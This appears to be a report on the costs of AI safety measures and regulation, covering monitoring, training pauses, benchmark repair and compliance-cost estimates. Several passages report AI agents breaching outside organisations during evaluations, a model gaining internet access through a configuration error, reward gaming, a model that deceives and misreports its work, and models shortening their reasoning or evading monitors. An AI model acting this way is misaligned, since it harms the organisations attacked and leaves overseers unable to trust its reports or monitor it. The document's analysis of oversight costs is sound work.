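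The assumed 90% catch rate is also generous. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven monitors to flag 1% of ordinary chats, ten times the rate in the example. He then worded 647 harmful requests bluntly, directly and indirectly. The model he tested, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

Those 340 are the requests where a monitor is most needed, since the model already refuses the others. The monitors that read only the text caught between 4% and 55% of them, and those that read the model's internal activity caught 21% to 24%. In the example, a monitor that caught 55% would still need about 3,300 hours of review a day, because reviewers would spend nearly all of that time on false alarms. The review time for each real case found would rise from 37 hours to about 61.

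### The cost of reading a model's reasoning

Reading requests and answers is often not enough to monitor an agent, because a harmful step can look like any other command. Some developers therefore also monitor the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works out what to do. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that its production safeguards, which it had switched off for the test, would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

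OpenAI has since said that it is investing significantly more computing power in monitoring chains of thought, and it describes an expansion of this monitoring in its own research. It aims to cover all workloads in which a model is connected to tools, which could require monitors to read a lot of text. In the earlier example of a 100-step job, a monitor that rereads the whole record at every step reads about 5 million tokens, just as the agent does. Reading each step only once takes 100,000 tokens and costs one-fiftieth as much, but a monitor that does this and keeps no memory of earlier steps could miss a plan that the agent carries out gradually.

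OpenAI also wants its automated monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident, so it has to pay people to be on call around the clock.

All of this spending achieves less if a model's reasoning reveals less. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessors. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that in one test, just telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

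OpenAI acknowledges in its safety overview of Astra that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, so it doesn't show that Astra does so in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and says it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, which would leave less for monitors to catch. But that reassurance comes from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and evaluations are less trustworthy when models can tell they are being tested.

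A less readable chain of thought costs about as much per token to monitor as a readable one. If the $5 million safeguard in the running example were a chain-of-thought monitor and the share of expected loss it prevented dropped to 20%, it would no longer reach the 25% it needs to pay for itself. There may not be a better alternative to switch to yet. The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, called chain-of-thought monitoring a core part of the company's strategy "that has no good substitute now".

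OpenAI says it wants to keep its models' reasoning readable, which could be expensive in itself. Longer reasoning costs more, so developers have a reason to train their models to reason as briefly as possible. A developer that doesn't do this, in order to protect its monitor, pays for the extra tokens on every request.

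## Which costs do first estimates leave out?

A developer can forecast computing bills and reviewers' wages before it adopts a safeguard. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had costs that such a forecast would leave out. They halted training runs and moved staff and computing power away from other work. Evaluators had to repair or abandon popular tests, and some tests did direct harm when the AI agents taking them broke into other organisations' systems.

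### Delays and pauses

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 incident OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and four unnamed services. OpenAI immediately paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could restart. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

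A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The two pauses add up to 25 days, but this total understates the time lost on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and overstates it for the smaller training runs and evaluations that continued in the meantime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted only on 28 August, ten days after the company had announced the two-week halt.

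OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened the model's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the original timing was unclear, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done (cited in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

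The cost of a delay depends on whether later models are delayed too. Suppose a new model would add $100 million a month to a company's profit, and its successor would add another $100 million a month. Delaying only the new model by two weeks costs about $50 million. If the successor also arrives two weeks late, the loss doubles. If the company shelves the new model, it loses $100 million a month until it has something equally good to sell. The cost of shelving the model doesn't include what the company spent on training it, because that money is gone either way.

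Society may lose less than the company does. Some customers will buy from a rival in the meantime, and the rival's gain offsets part of the company's loss.

### Staff moved off their usual work

Anthropic began a company-wide security push in early April 2026, about three months before the July incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

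At $150 an hour and 40 hours a week, 150 engineers cost $900,000 a week, or $9 million over ten weeks. An estimate that counted only new spending would put this at zero, because Anthropic would have paid the engineers anyway. But the company gave up the features they would otherwise have built. These were probably worth more than $9 million, since companies generally hire engineers whose work they expect to be worth more than their pay.

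Anthropic also lost training time. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules that models train on, for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated them only after repairs. The company can calculate the cost of the three lost days from its computing bill, but to estimate the cost of the freeze it would have to guess how much a month of new training tasks would have improved its models.

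### Taking computing power from customers or from research

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring of training and evaluations uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though the share varies widely. If all of a company's chips are busy, monitoring takes computing power away from serving customers or doing research, and those losses don't appear on a bill.

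*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources using a mathematical model, though for safety research rather than monitoring. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines one AI company that gives 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating programmers' work to outperforming top experts. In the model, a regulator tries to minimise the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, while limiting how much service customers give up and how long each advance is delayed.

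The danger at any moment, called the hazard, is

hazard = (risk from operating at the current capability + risk from gaining capability) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Gan assumes that what a company learns from each month of safety research, at the usual 5% share of computing power, reduces all later hazard by about 8%. Half of this learning happens without dedicated computing power, for example when the company studies models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share given to safety, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

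If the computing power comes from what customers use, every advance arrives on time, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, safety knowledge has longer to build up before the most dangerous models arrive, but the company spends longer at each dangerous level and customers wait longer for better models. With half the research share, the company reaches the level expected at the end of the 18 months only about four months late, partly because its stock of chips keeps growing.

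In the main version of the model, taking computing power from research reduces the hazard 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, but customers lose 68% more in services. Taking it from customers therefore means a smaller loss of services for the same reduction in hazard. This assumes that customers can use all the chips no longer needed for research at the end of the period. If they can't use any of them, taking computing power from research means the smaller loss.

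Taking computing power from research is also cheaper if research starts with more than 64% of the total. Gan points out that at least 73% of one leading company's spending on computing in 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. By those figures, that company would be above the threshold.

When customers give up services worth about 2.1 months of the 18, and the company does more of its safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. H roughly halves in both cases. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers either final probability by less than one further percentage point.

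These percentages are outputs of a model, and nobody has measured any of them. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario. Gan also assumed how effective safety research is, setting it so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the same example's estimate of the risk under rules that make developers show that their models are safe, and Gan chose to treat those rules as a 12-month pause. The fall to 51% is therefore not evidence that safety research works this well. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking computing power from capability research would reduce the hazard less than taking it from customers.

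### Tests that wear out

Tests need upkeep because they contain mistakes, because models may see the answers during training, and because the best models eventually get nearly everything right. SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming problems, had the first two faults. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 problems. In February 2026, at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these were flawed, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. The rate for the whole test is probably well below 59.4%, since problems that models often fail are more likely to be faulty. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could recall the original solution or exact wording of some problems.

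OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 of its problems. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the required work.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company later had five engineers review each of 286 suspicious tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and stopped recommending the benchmark. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests probably explain part of this. Copying may explain more, because some models took solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular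 AI coding test is broken*.

The three rounds of checking took at least 7,355 individual reviews. If each review took an hour at $150, they cost about $1.1 million in total. OpenAI no longer recommends either test.

Grading errors in a test can also lead to bad safety decisions. A dangerous model can look too weak to need a safeguard if the test marks its correct answers wrong, and a developer may pay for safeguards that a harmless model doesn't need if the test marks wrong answers correct.

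FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very hard mathematics problems, also needed repairs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By 12 June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original set in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Checking the problems takes scarce expertise, since a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days.

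The errors had lowered scores but had little effect on how models ranked, so the old version was still useful for comparing them. But the corrected version had little room left to measure improvement. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest section on the day the corrected version came out, which left only about five of that section's 43 problems for telling better models apart.

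Tests of dangerous abilities wear out in the same way. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 flaws made public more recently. Later models may see those in training too.

A test costs more per year the sooner it has to be replaced. A $1 million test costs $200,000 a year if it lasts five years and $1 million if it lasts one. For a developer that tests four models a year, that is $50,000 or $250,000 per model. In the running example, the weak evaluation was worth less than $0.4 million a year per model to a developer that would otherwise have safeguarded everything. Replacing the test every year would use up more than half of that gain.

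### Harm done by testing

OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had breached three organisations from an outside evaluator's test environment, which had been connected to the internet by mistake. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

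In all these tests, evaluators ran the models without their usual safeguards to find out what they could do. Anthropic adds that cybersecurity evaluations encourage models to persist and find ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run such evaluations many thousands of times.

If each of 5,000 independent runs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 39%. The expected number of breaches is 0.5, so at $5 million each, the expected harm is $2.5 million. That would offset most of the $3.4 million a year per model that the weak evaluation was worth to a developer that would otherwise have safeguarded nothing. It is more than six times what the evaluation was worth to a developer that would otherwise have safeguarded everything.

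Much of this harm falls on the organisations that the agents attack, so it may not appear in a developer's accounts. Investigations add to the cost. METR used $400,000 of credits in six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Making tests safer also costs money. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and has resumed them under stricter rules. By default, evaluators must now keep the models off the internet, check the isolation before each evaluation and monitor the models as they work.

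Tests can also bring unexpected benefits. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and updated versions have since been released, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Does the cost belong to the safety measure or to the hazard?

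Estimates should count a cost toward a safety measure only if it would not have arisen without that measure. The breach of Hugging Face would not have happened that July without the evaluation. If OpenAI is right that its production safeguards would have prevented the attack, the damage resulted from testing without them and should be counted in the evaluation's cost.

The cost of the pauses is harder to assign. OpenAI spent them closing gaps in its research systems, which it would have needed to do even if it had never run the evaluation. In the September incident, a research model found a gap by itself. Much of the repair work is therefore a cost of developing models that can break out. If the July incident just made OpenAI do this work sooner, only the extra cost of doing it early and in a hurry should count as a cost of the evaluation.

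An accountant who credits an evaluation with the harm that a pause prevented must also charge it with the cost of the pause. Suppose a $1 million test reveals a danger, and the company responds with a pause that costs $50 million and prevents $80 million of expected loss. The test and the pause together are worth $29 million. The test would appear to lose $51 million if the accountant charged it with the pause but credited the prevented loss to "better security", and to gain $79 million if the accountant credited it with the prevented loss but left out the pause.

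Some of the costs are ordinary business costs rather than costs of AI safety. Anthropic's engineers worked on reliability and privacy as well as security, and any large software company has to pay for that work. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to misreport its work would also have annoyed paying customers, so OpenAI might have held the model back for commercial reasons alone. If so, the lost sales are a cost of product quality rather than safety.

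## How do governments estimate the cost of AI safety rules, and how accurate are the estimates?

When a government makes a safety measure compulsory, officials have to estimate what it will cost companies they don't run, usually before any company has complied. The standard method is to count working hours:

cost = number of companies × (hours per company × hourly wage + outside fees)

Officials estimate costs separately for the first year, when companies set up new procedures, and for later years, when they mostly keep those procedures up to date. Suppose a rule covers 20 companies, and in the first year each spends 200 hours on it at $100 an hour and pays an outside lawyer $10,000. The first year costs $600,000 in total. If each company then needs 50 hours a year and no lawyer, each later year costs $100,000 in total. Disputes are almost always about the inputs, because the arithmetic is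 easy.

### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report to it every quarter. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) covered anyone in the US who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, acquired a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. They would have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about their training plans, security, ownership of model weights and safety test results.

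| Input | Official figure | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0 to 15 | The cost per company is uncertain from the start |
| Hours | 5,000 a year for all companies together | 333 each if 15 companies report, 1,000 each if five do |
| Wage | None | At $150 an hour, $750,000 a year in total, or $50,000 each for 15 companies |
| Outside fees | None | Any lawyers or consultants would cost extra |
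| First year and later years | No split | The same 5,000 hours every year |

The proposal doesn't explain where the 5,000 hours came from. The bureau had sent such companies a compulsory survey that January, so it could have asked them how long it took to answer.

Trade bodies thought the schedule too demanding. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted annual reports, and CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, asked for one or two reports a year and 60 days to answer questions. Both also told the bureau that its estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. The highest figure AEI found came from Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. At $150 an hour, the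 upper figure would pay for about 5,400 hours, which is more than the bureau's estimate for all companies combined. Wan's own company was unlikely to be covered by the rule, so the figure is not based on experience of complying with it.

Even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, $500,000 a year would be little to a company that can train such a model. A more important limitation is that the 5,000 hours cover reporting but not the tests whose results the bureau wanted to see. Leaving out the tests is reasonable if the companies would have run them anyway. But if the rule led a company to commission even one basic independent audit, at $300,000 or more, the audit would cost at least six times as much as the reporting.

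President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, so there may never be real reports to check the forecast against.

### California's estimates

California's estimates for its privacy regulations include the wages that the Commerce Department left out. As AEI reported in March 2025, the regulations require a risk assessment from businesses that sell personal data, handle sensitive data or use automated systems for significant decisions. Economists working for the state estimated that this would take 120 hours in the first year and cost each business $6,768, at $56.40 an hour. They calculated that wage as the simple average for office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), as if each group did a third of the work.

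The economists did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would need an assessment. They calculated first-year costs for 25%, 50% and 100% of the businesses, which came to $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, and used the average, about $207 million. They estimated that each later year would cost 15% to 30% of that average, or $31 million to $62 million.

The estimate also depends on the wage assumed. AEI points out that small businesses may have to hire consultants, and at $148 an hour the same 120 hours would cost $17,760.

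Another requirement is that businesses tell consumers about automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, and let them opt out. The economists assumed this would take 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time per business, and estimated a total cost of $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million a year after that.

AEI argues that the state's cost figures are too low, but its own ten-year totals are much too high. Using the state's figures, it puts the ten-year cost of the risk assessments at $4.4 billion to $7 billion. Adding the first-year cost to the costs of the nine later years gives only $486 million to $765 million, even before discounting. AEI seems to have added up the ten years and then counted that sum again for every year. Its totals for automated decisions are too high by the same factor of about nine.

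Much less is known about the cost of SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as letting companies design their own risk management and requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it. The largest developers already tested their models and published safety policies, so their extra cost is probably mostly paperwork, as under the Commerce proposal. A newer developer might have to build the whole process.

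Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. If 15 companies each bought a first-level audit at the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate, the total would be $4.5 million to $9 million a year. Second-level audits would bring it to at least $15 million. These figures are rough, partly because the count of 15 companies comes from the Commerce Department rather than Illinois.

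### The European Union's 17%

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act drew on a study by the research institute CEPS and two consultancies. The study estimated that the Act's main requirements would add 17% to the cost of an AI system, or €34,000 for a system that costs €200,000. The estimate applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that grades students, and companies that already did some of what the Act requires would pay less. The study assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk.

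The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the same study to calculate that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) argued in response that the think tank had probably applied the 17% to all investment in AI. If only 10% of systems are high-risk, the €31 billion falls to about €3.1 billion, and it falls further because companies already meet some of the requirements.

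CEPS's arithmetic is right, but its 10% was an assumption, and the total is proportional to it. The Commission's range of 5% to 15% gives about €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, doubted that the share would be as low as 10%, given how broadly the draft defined high risk, and asked for a new assessment.

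The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, which are a company's documented procedures for designing and checking its products. CEPS estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation apparently added the higher setup figure to one year of maintenance and told small businesses to expect costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said the Commission left this cost out because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures.

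Each side's figure fits a different kind of company. A maker of medical devices probably already has a quality management system, while a start-up selling its first recruitment software probably doesn't. A cost of €193,000 is 19% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in €1 million, and 0.2% for one that takes in €100 million. Intellera (2022), a consultancy, warned that costs of this kind could cripple small firms and criticised the study for not distinguishing between companies that provide AI and companies that use it.

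Some outside fees are now published. BSI (2025), a certification company, charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system under the Act. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine that still uses the disputed total, cites a German AI Association estimate of €300,000 a year per company, including more than €200,000 for certification. At BSI's rate, €200,000 would buy about 84 days of assessment, so the estimate either assumes very thorough assessments or includes much more than the assessor's time.

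In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) projects savings of about €297 million to €433 million but doesn't state over what period. The Commission did no full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no real alternatives to compare. It also expects to need 53 staff to take over supervision from national authorities, a cost to government that the formula for companies leaves out. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure, savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but this covers its whole package on data, cybersecurity and AI.

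Eunews (2025) reports that simpler technical documentation for smaller companies should save at least €225 million a year. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate, because if the Act would have cost about €1.1 billion in 2025 (10% of the think tank's €10.9 billion), lighter documentation for some companies would save a fifth of the entire cost. The 2021 study's estimate may have been too low, the new savings estimate may be too high, or companies may now spend more on AI than expected in 2021.

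Nobody will be able to check the estimates against actual costs soon, because a version of the Omnibus took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) schedules an evaluation of the Act for 2029.

### Asking language models for a second opinion

To check official figures another way, AEI asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer and estimate how many hours it would take to comply with the Commerce and California rules.

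| Hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |
| California risk assessments, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California risk assessments, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| California automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |

The Commerce results don't support AEI's conclusion that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than officials did and that officials may systematically underestimate costs. One model's estimate was 16% below the official figure of 333 hours per company, one was 14% above it, and Claude's, at 1,140 hours, was more than three times as high. AEI derived the per-company figure itself by dividing the official total of 5,000 hours by 15 companies. If only five companies had to report, the figure would be 1,000 hours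 each, not far from Claude's estimate.

The results for later years are more consistent, since all three models' estimates were higher than California's. The state's estimate of 18 hours, just over two working days, looks short for a yearly review of a risk assessment. But the models' estimates are not based on experience of complying with rules. They may be similar because the models were trained on similar texts, including complaints about red tape and advice from consultants who sell compliance services. The exercise compares one set of guesses with another, and AEI itself calls all the estimates "heroic".

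AEI also cites a 2018 US Government Accountability Office review of 200 official estimates of paperwork burdens. In 76 of them, the agencies had not converted hours into money. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. These findings are good evidence that such estimates are unreliable, but not that they are usually too low.

### Forecasts against actual costs

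The only real test of a cost forecast is to compare it with what companies later spent. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) did this for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and safety at work. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

The working paper by Harrington and colleagues (1999) covers 25 of these cases in more detail. In the paper, a forecast counts as accurate if the actual cost was within 25% of the forecast or within the agency's own range. By that standard, 12 forecasts of total cost were too high, two were too low, five were accurate and six were unclear.

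For the two main US agencies that regulate the environment and workplace safety, total costs came in below forecast partly because the rules removed less pollution than expected, which meant less protection for the public. Their forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as too high. When the workplace agency limited emissions from coke ovens, for example, it underestimated the cost of each reduction, but many plants did not fully comply, so the total was still below the forecast. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* describes a later series of reviews, which found that regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten out of 22 rules by at least 25% and underestimated those of six.

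An AI rule could look cheap for the same reason. If only eight of 15 developers filed the reports the Commerce Department wanted, the paperwork would cost about half the forecast, but the government would get no reports on the other seven developers' models.

A better reason for costs below forecast is that companies find cheaper ways to comply. The workplace agency's limits on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, cost a fifth to a quarter of the forecast, after a new production process came on the market within a year. Car makers replaced one ozone-destroying coolant with a compound that nobody could produce commercially when analysts made the first forecast. Costs were most often below forecast where companies could choose their own methods. Agencies overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules that relied on economic incentives such as tradable permits. Legal Planet's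 *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) similarly concludes from a US rule on mercury that flexibility about methods generally lowers costs.

The same could easily happen with AI. Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of inference in the 2025 design and roughly 1% in the 2026 design. A government that had required such classifiers in 2025 and assumed their cost would stay the same would have overestimated the added computing cost more than twentyfold within about a year. A rule that required the 2025 design specifically would have prevented most of the saving.

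Agencies get much of their data from the companies they regulate, which have an incentive to overstate costs because they can hope for a weaker rule if the costs look high. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?* lists this incentive among about 20 problems with official estimates, along with small samples and a failure to subtract the cost of measures that earlier rules already required. Harrington and colleagues add that companies complain when an estimate is too low, while nobody presses the agency to correct one that is too high. Some agencies also deliberately estimate the highest plausible cost, because a court may later ask whether companies could afford the rule. For public construction projects, the incentive is to underestimate costs, because the officials and contractors who want a project gain from a low estimate.

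Agencies also soften rules late in the process and don't always update the estimate. The EU's Omnibus softened the AI Act after the 2021 study, so anyone comparing that study's estimate with actual spending will have to allow for the change.

The evidence from these 28 rules does not automatically apply to AI. Harrington and colleagues could include only rules that someone had studied afterwards, and they worried that their sample had too many rules based on economic incentives, which tend to turn out cheap. Polluters also had years to adapt to fixed limits, while the Commerce Department expected to keep changing its threshold as AI developed.

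The comparisons also cover only direct costs. Official forecasts generally leave out managers' attention, disrupted production and innovations that companies give up. Harrington and colleagues cite economy-wide models in which the full cost of regulation is 30% to 50% higher than the direct cost. For AI, the omitted share could be much larger, because the direct cost of a reporting rule is so small. In the earlier example, a two-week delay to one new model cost a company about $50 million. If quarterly reporting caused one such delay, that delay would cost as much as 67 years of paperwork for all 15 companies.

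## Do the usual corrections for optimism and contingency fit AI safety measures?

Harrington and colleagues found that US officials overestimated the total cost of rules more often than they underestimated it. Public buildings, roads and IT systems, by contrast, cost more on average than their planners expected. Optimism bias is the systematic tendency of appraisers to set costs and durations too low and benefits too high. British appraisers correct for it by adding a percentage, the optimism adjustment, to their early estimates. For software the adjustment can be as high as 200%, so a developer that applied the full 200% to an AI safeguard would triple its budget.

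### Where the percentages come from

The standard figures come from Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002). The Treasury hired the engineering consultancy to compare what large public projects had cost with what planners had expected. Until then, the Treasury had recommended a 6% discount rate that included a hidden allowance for risk. This applied the same allowance to very different projects and favoured those that put off their costs, so the Treasury wanted to replace it with explicit percentages for each type of project.

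Mott MacDonald looked at 80 projects from the previous 20 years, each worth more than £40 million, and found enough information on 50. It measured optimism bias as

(actual − estimated) ÷ estimated × 100%

On average, government projects bought in the conventional way cost 47% more to build and took 17% longer than estimated. Equipment and development projects, a category that includes software, did worst, costing 214% more and taking 54% longer.

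HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* turned the results into a table of ranges for six types of project, including these four:

| Project type | Added to cost | Added to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings, such as offices | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard civil engineering, such as innovative rail projects | 6–66% | 3–25% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 10–200% | 10–54% |
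| Outsourcing, including IT services | 0–41% (operating cost) | no figure |

The upper figure for cost is close to the historical average rather than a worst case, so many projects will exceed it. The lower figure is a target rather than a best case. Mott MacDonald thought a well-managed project could reach it by the time the client signed the contract.

The evidence behind the software figures is also thin. Mott MacDonald had fewer projects for equipment and outsourcing than for buildings and civil engineering, and it admits that a single project greatly affected the 214% average. For example, five projects would average 214% if four overran by 50% and one by 870%. Mott MacDonald also noticed that clients tended to abandon newer projects of this type once the overrun reached 150%, so the 200% is more than many clients would now tolerate.

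HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), the web page for this table, lists no update since April 2013. So an appraiser who uses the table today is correcting for mistakes planners made more than 20 years ago.

### What the 2026 rules require

The UK government now expects appraisers to measure how far their own organisation's past forecasts missed on average, and to look at similar proposals by similar bodies. They may use the generic table only if their organisation has no such evidence. The Department for Transport, for example, had a team from Oxford Global Projects research optimism bias rates for UK infrastructure. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) then reviewed that work for the department in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*.

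An AI developer could do the same on a small scale. If its last eight safeguards cost an average of 30% more than planned, it should add 30% to the estimate for the ninth, even if the Treasury's table gives a different figure. To do this, it has to keep its original estimates, including those for safeguards it later redesigned.

Appraisers must also lengthen their estimates of duration and reduce their estimates of benefits. They make the adjustment at the start, then shrink it as they identify specific risks and pay to prevent them, if prevention costs less than the risk it removes.

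HM Treasury's older guidance gives a method for the shrinking. It divides the upper figure among its causes. For the cost of equipment and development, an inadequate business case (mostly vague requirements) accounts for 18% of the overrun, technology for another 18%, innovation for 17% and complex design for 10%, with smaller shares for seven other causes. The appraiser judges how much of each cause the project has dealt with, from 0 for none to 1 for all, and calculates

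remaining adjustment = upper figure × (1 − sum of (share of each cause × fraction dealt with))

A project that fully fixed its business case and did nothing else would reduce its correction from 200% to 164%. The guidance allows a reduction only if there is clear, independently verified evidence for it. Without this condition, an optimistic team could get a reduction by declaring its risks solved.

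### The argument for borrowing someone else's errors

A developer without a record of its own has to borrow one. The past projects whose forecast errors an appraiser uses to correct a new estimate are called a reference class. The argument for applying the Treasury's percentages to an AI safety measure has three premises:

1. Past estimates in the reference class were systematically wrong, rather than too high about as often and by as much as they were too low.
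2. The AI safety measure resembles the projects in that class.
3. The estimate for the measure is likely to be wrong in the same direction.

If all three are true, the developer should adjust its estimate by roughly the average error of the class.

The premise about direction is needed even when projects are similar, because the error also depends on who makes the estimate and what they want. A safety team that wants money for a monitor may underestimate the cost, while a company that opposes a rule requiring the same monitor may overestimate it, so the two estimates need opposite corrections.

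Some causes of optimism probably apply to AI companies as much as to governments. The National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) describes unrealistic expectations as a long-standing problem that public managers widely recognise. It names project complexity and whether an organisation's culture encourages challenge among the contributing factors. AI safeguards can be complex, and a company racing to release a model may not welcome staff who doubt the schedule. The argument is therefore plausible for AI in general, but its premises need checking for each kind of measure.

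### Building a monitor

The argument works best for the cost of building a monitor. The Treasury's category explicitly covers software development and "leading edge projects". Mott MacDonald attributes the category's large overruns to the difficulty of defining what the client needs, which is less tangible than a building. A team building a monitor for AI agents has this problem too. It may not know at the start which behaviour the monitor should flag, and the company may replace the agent before the monitor is ready.

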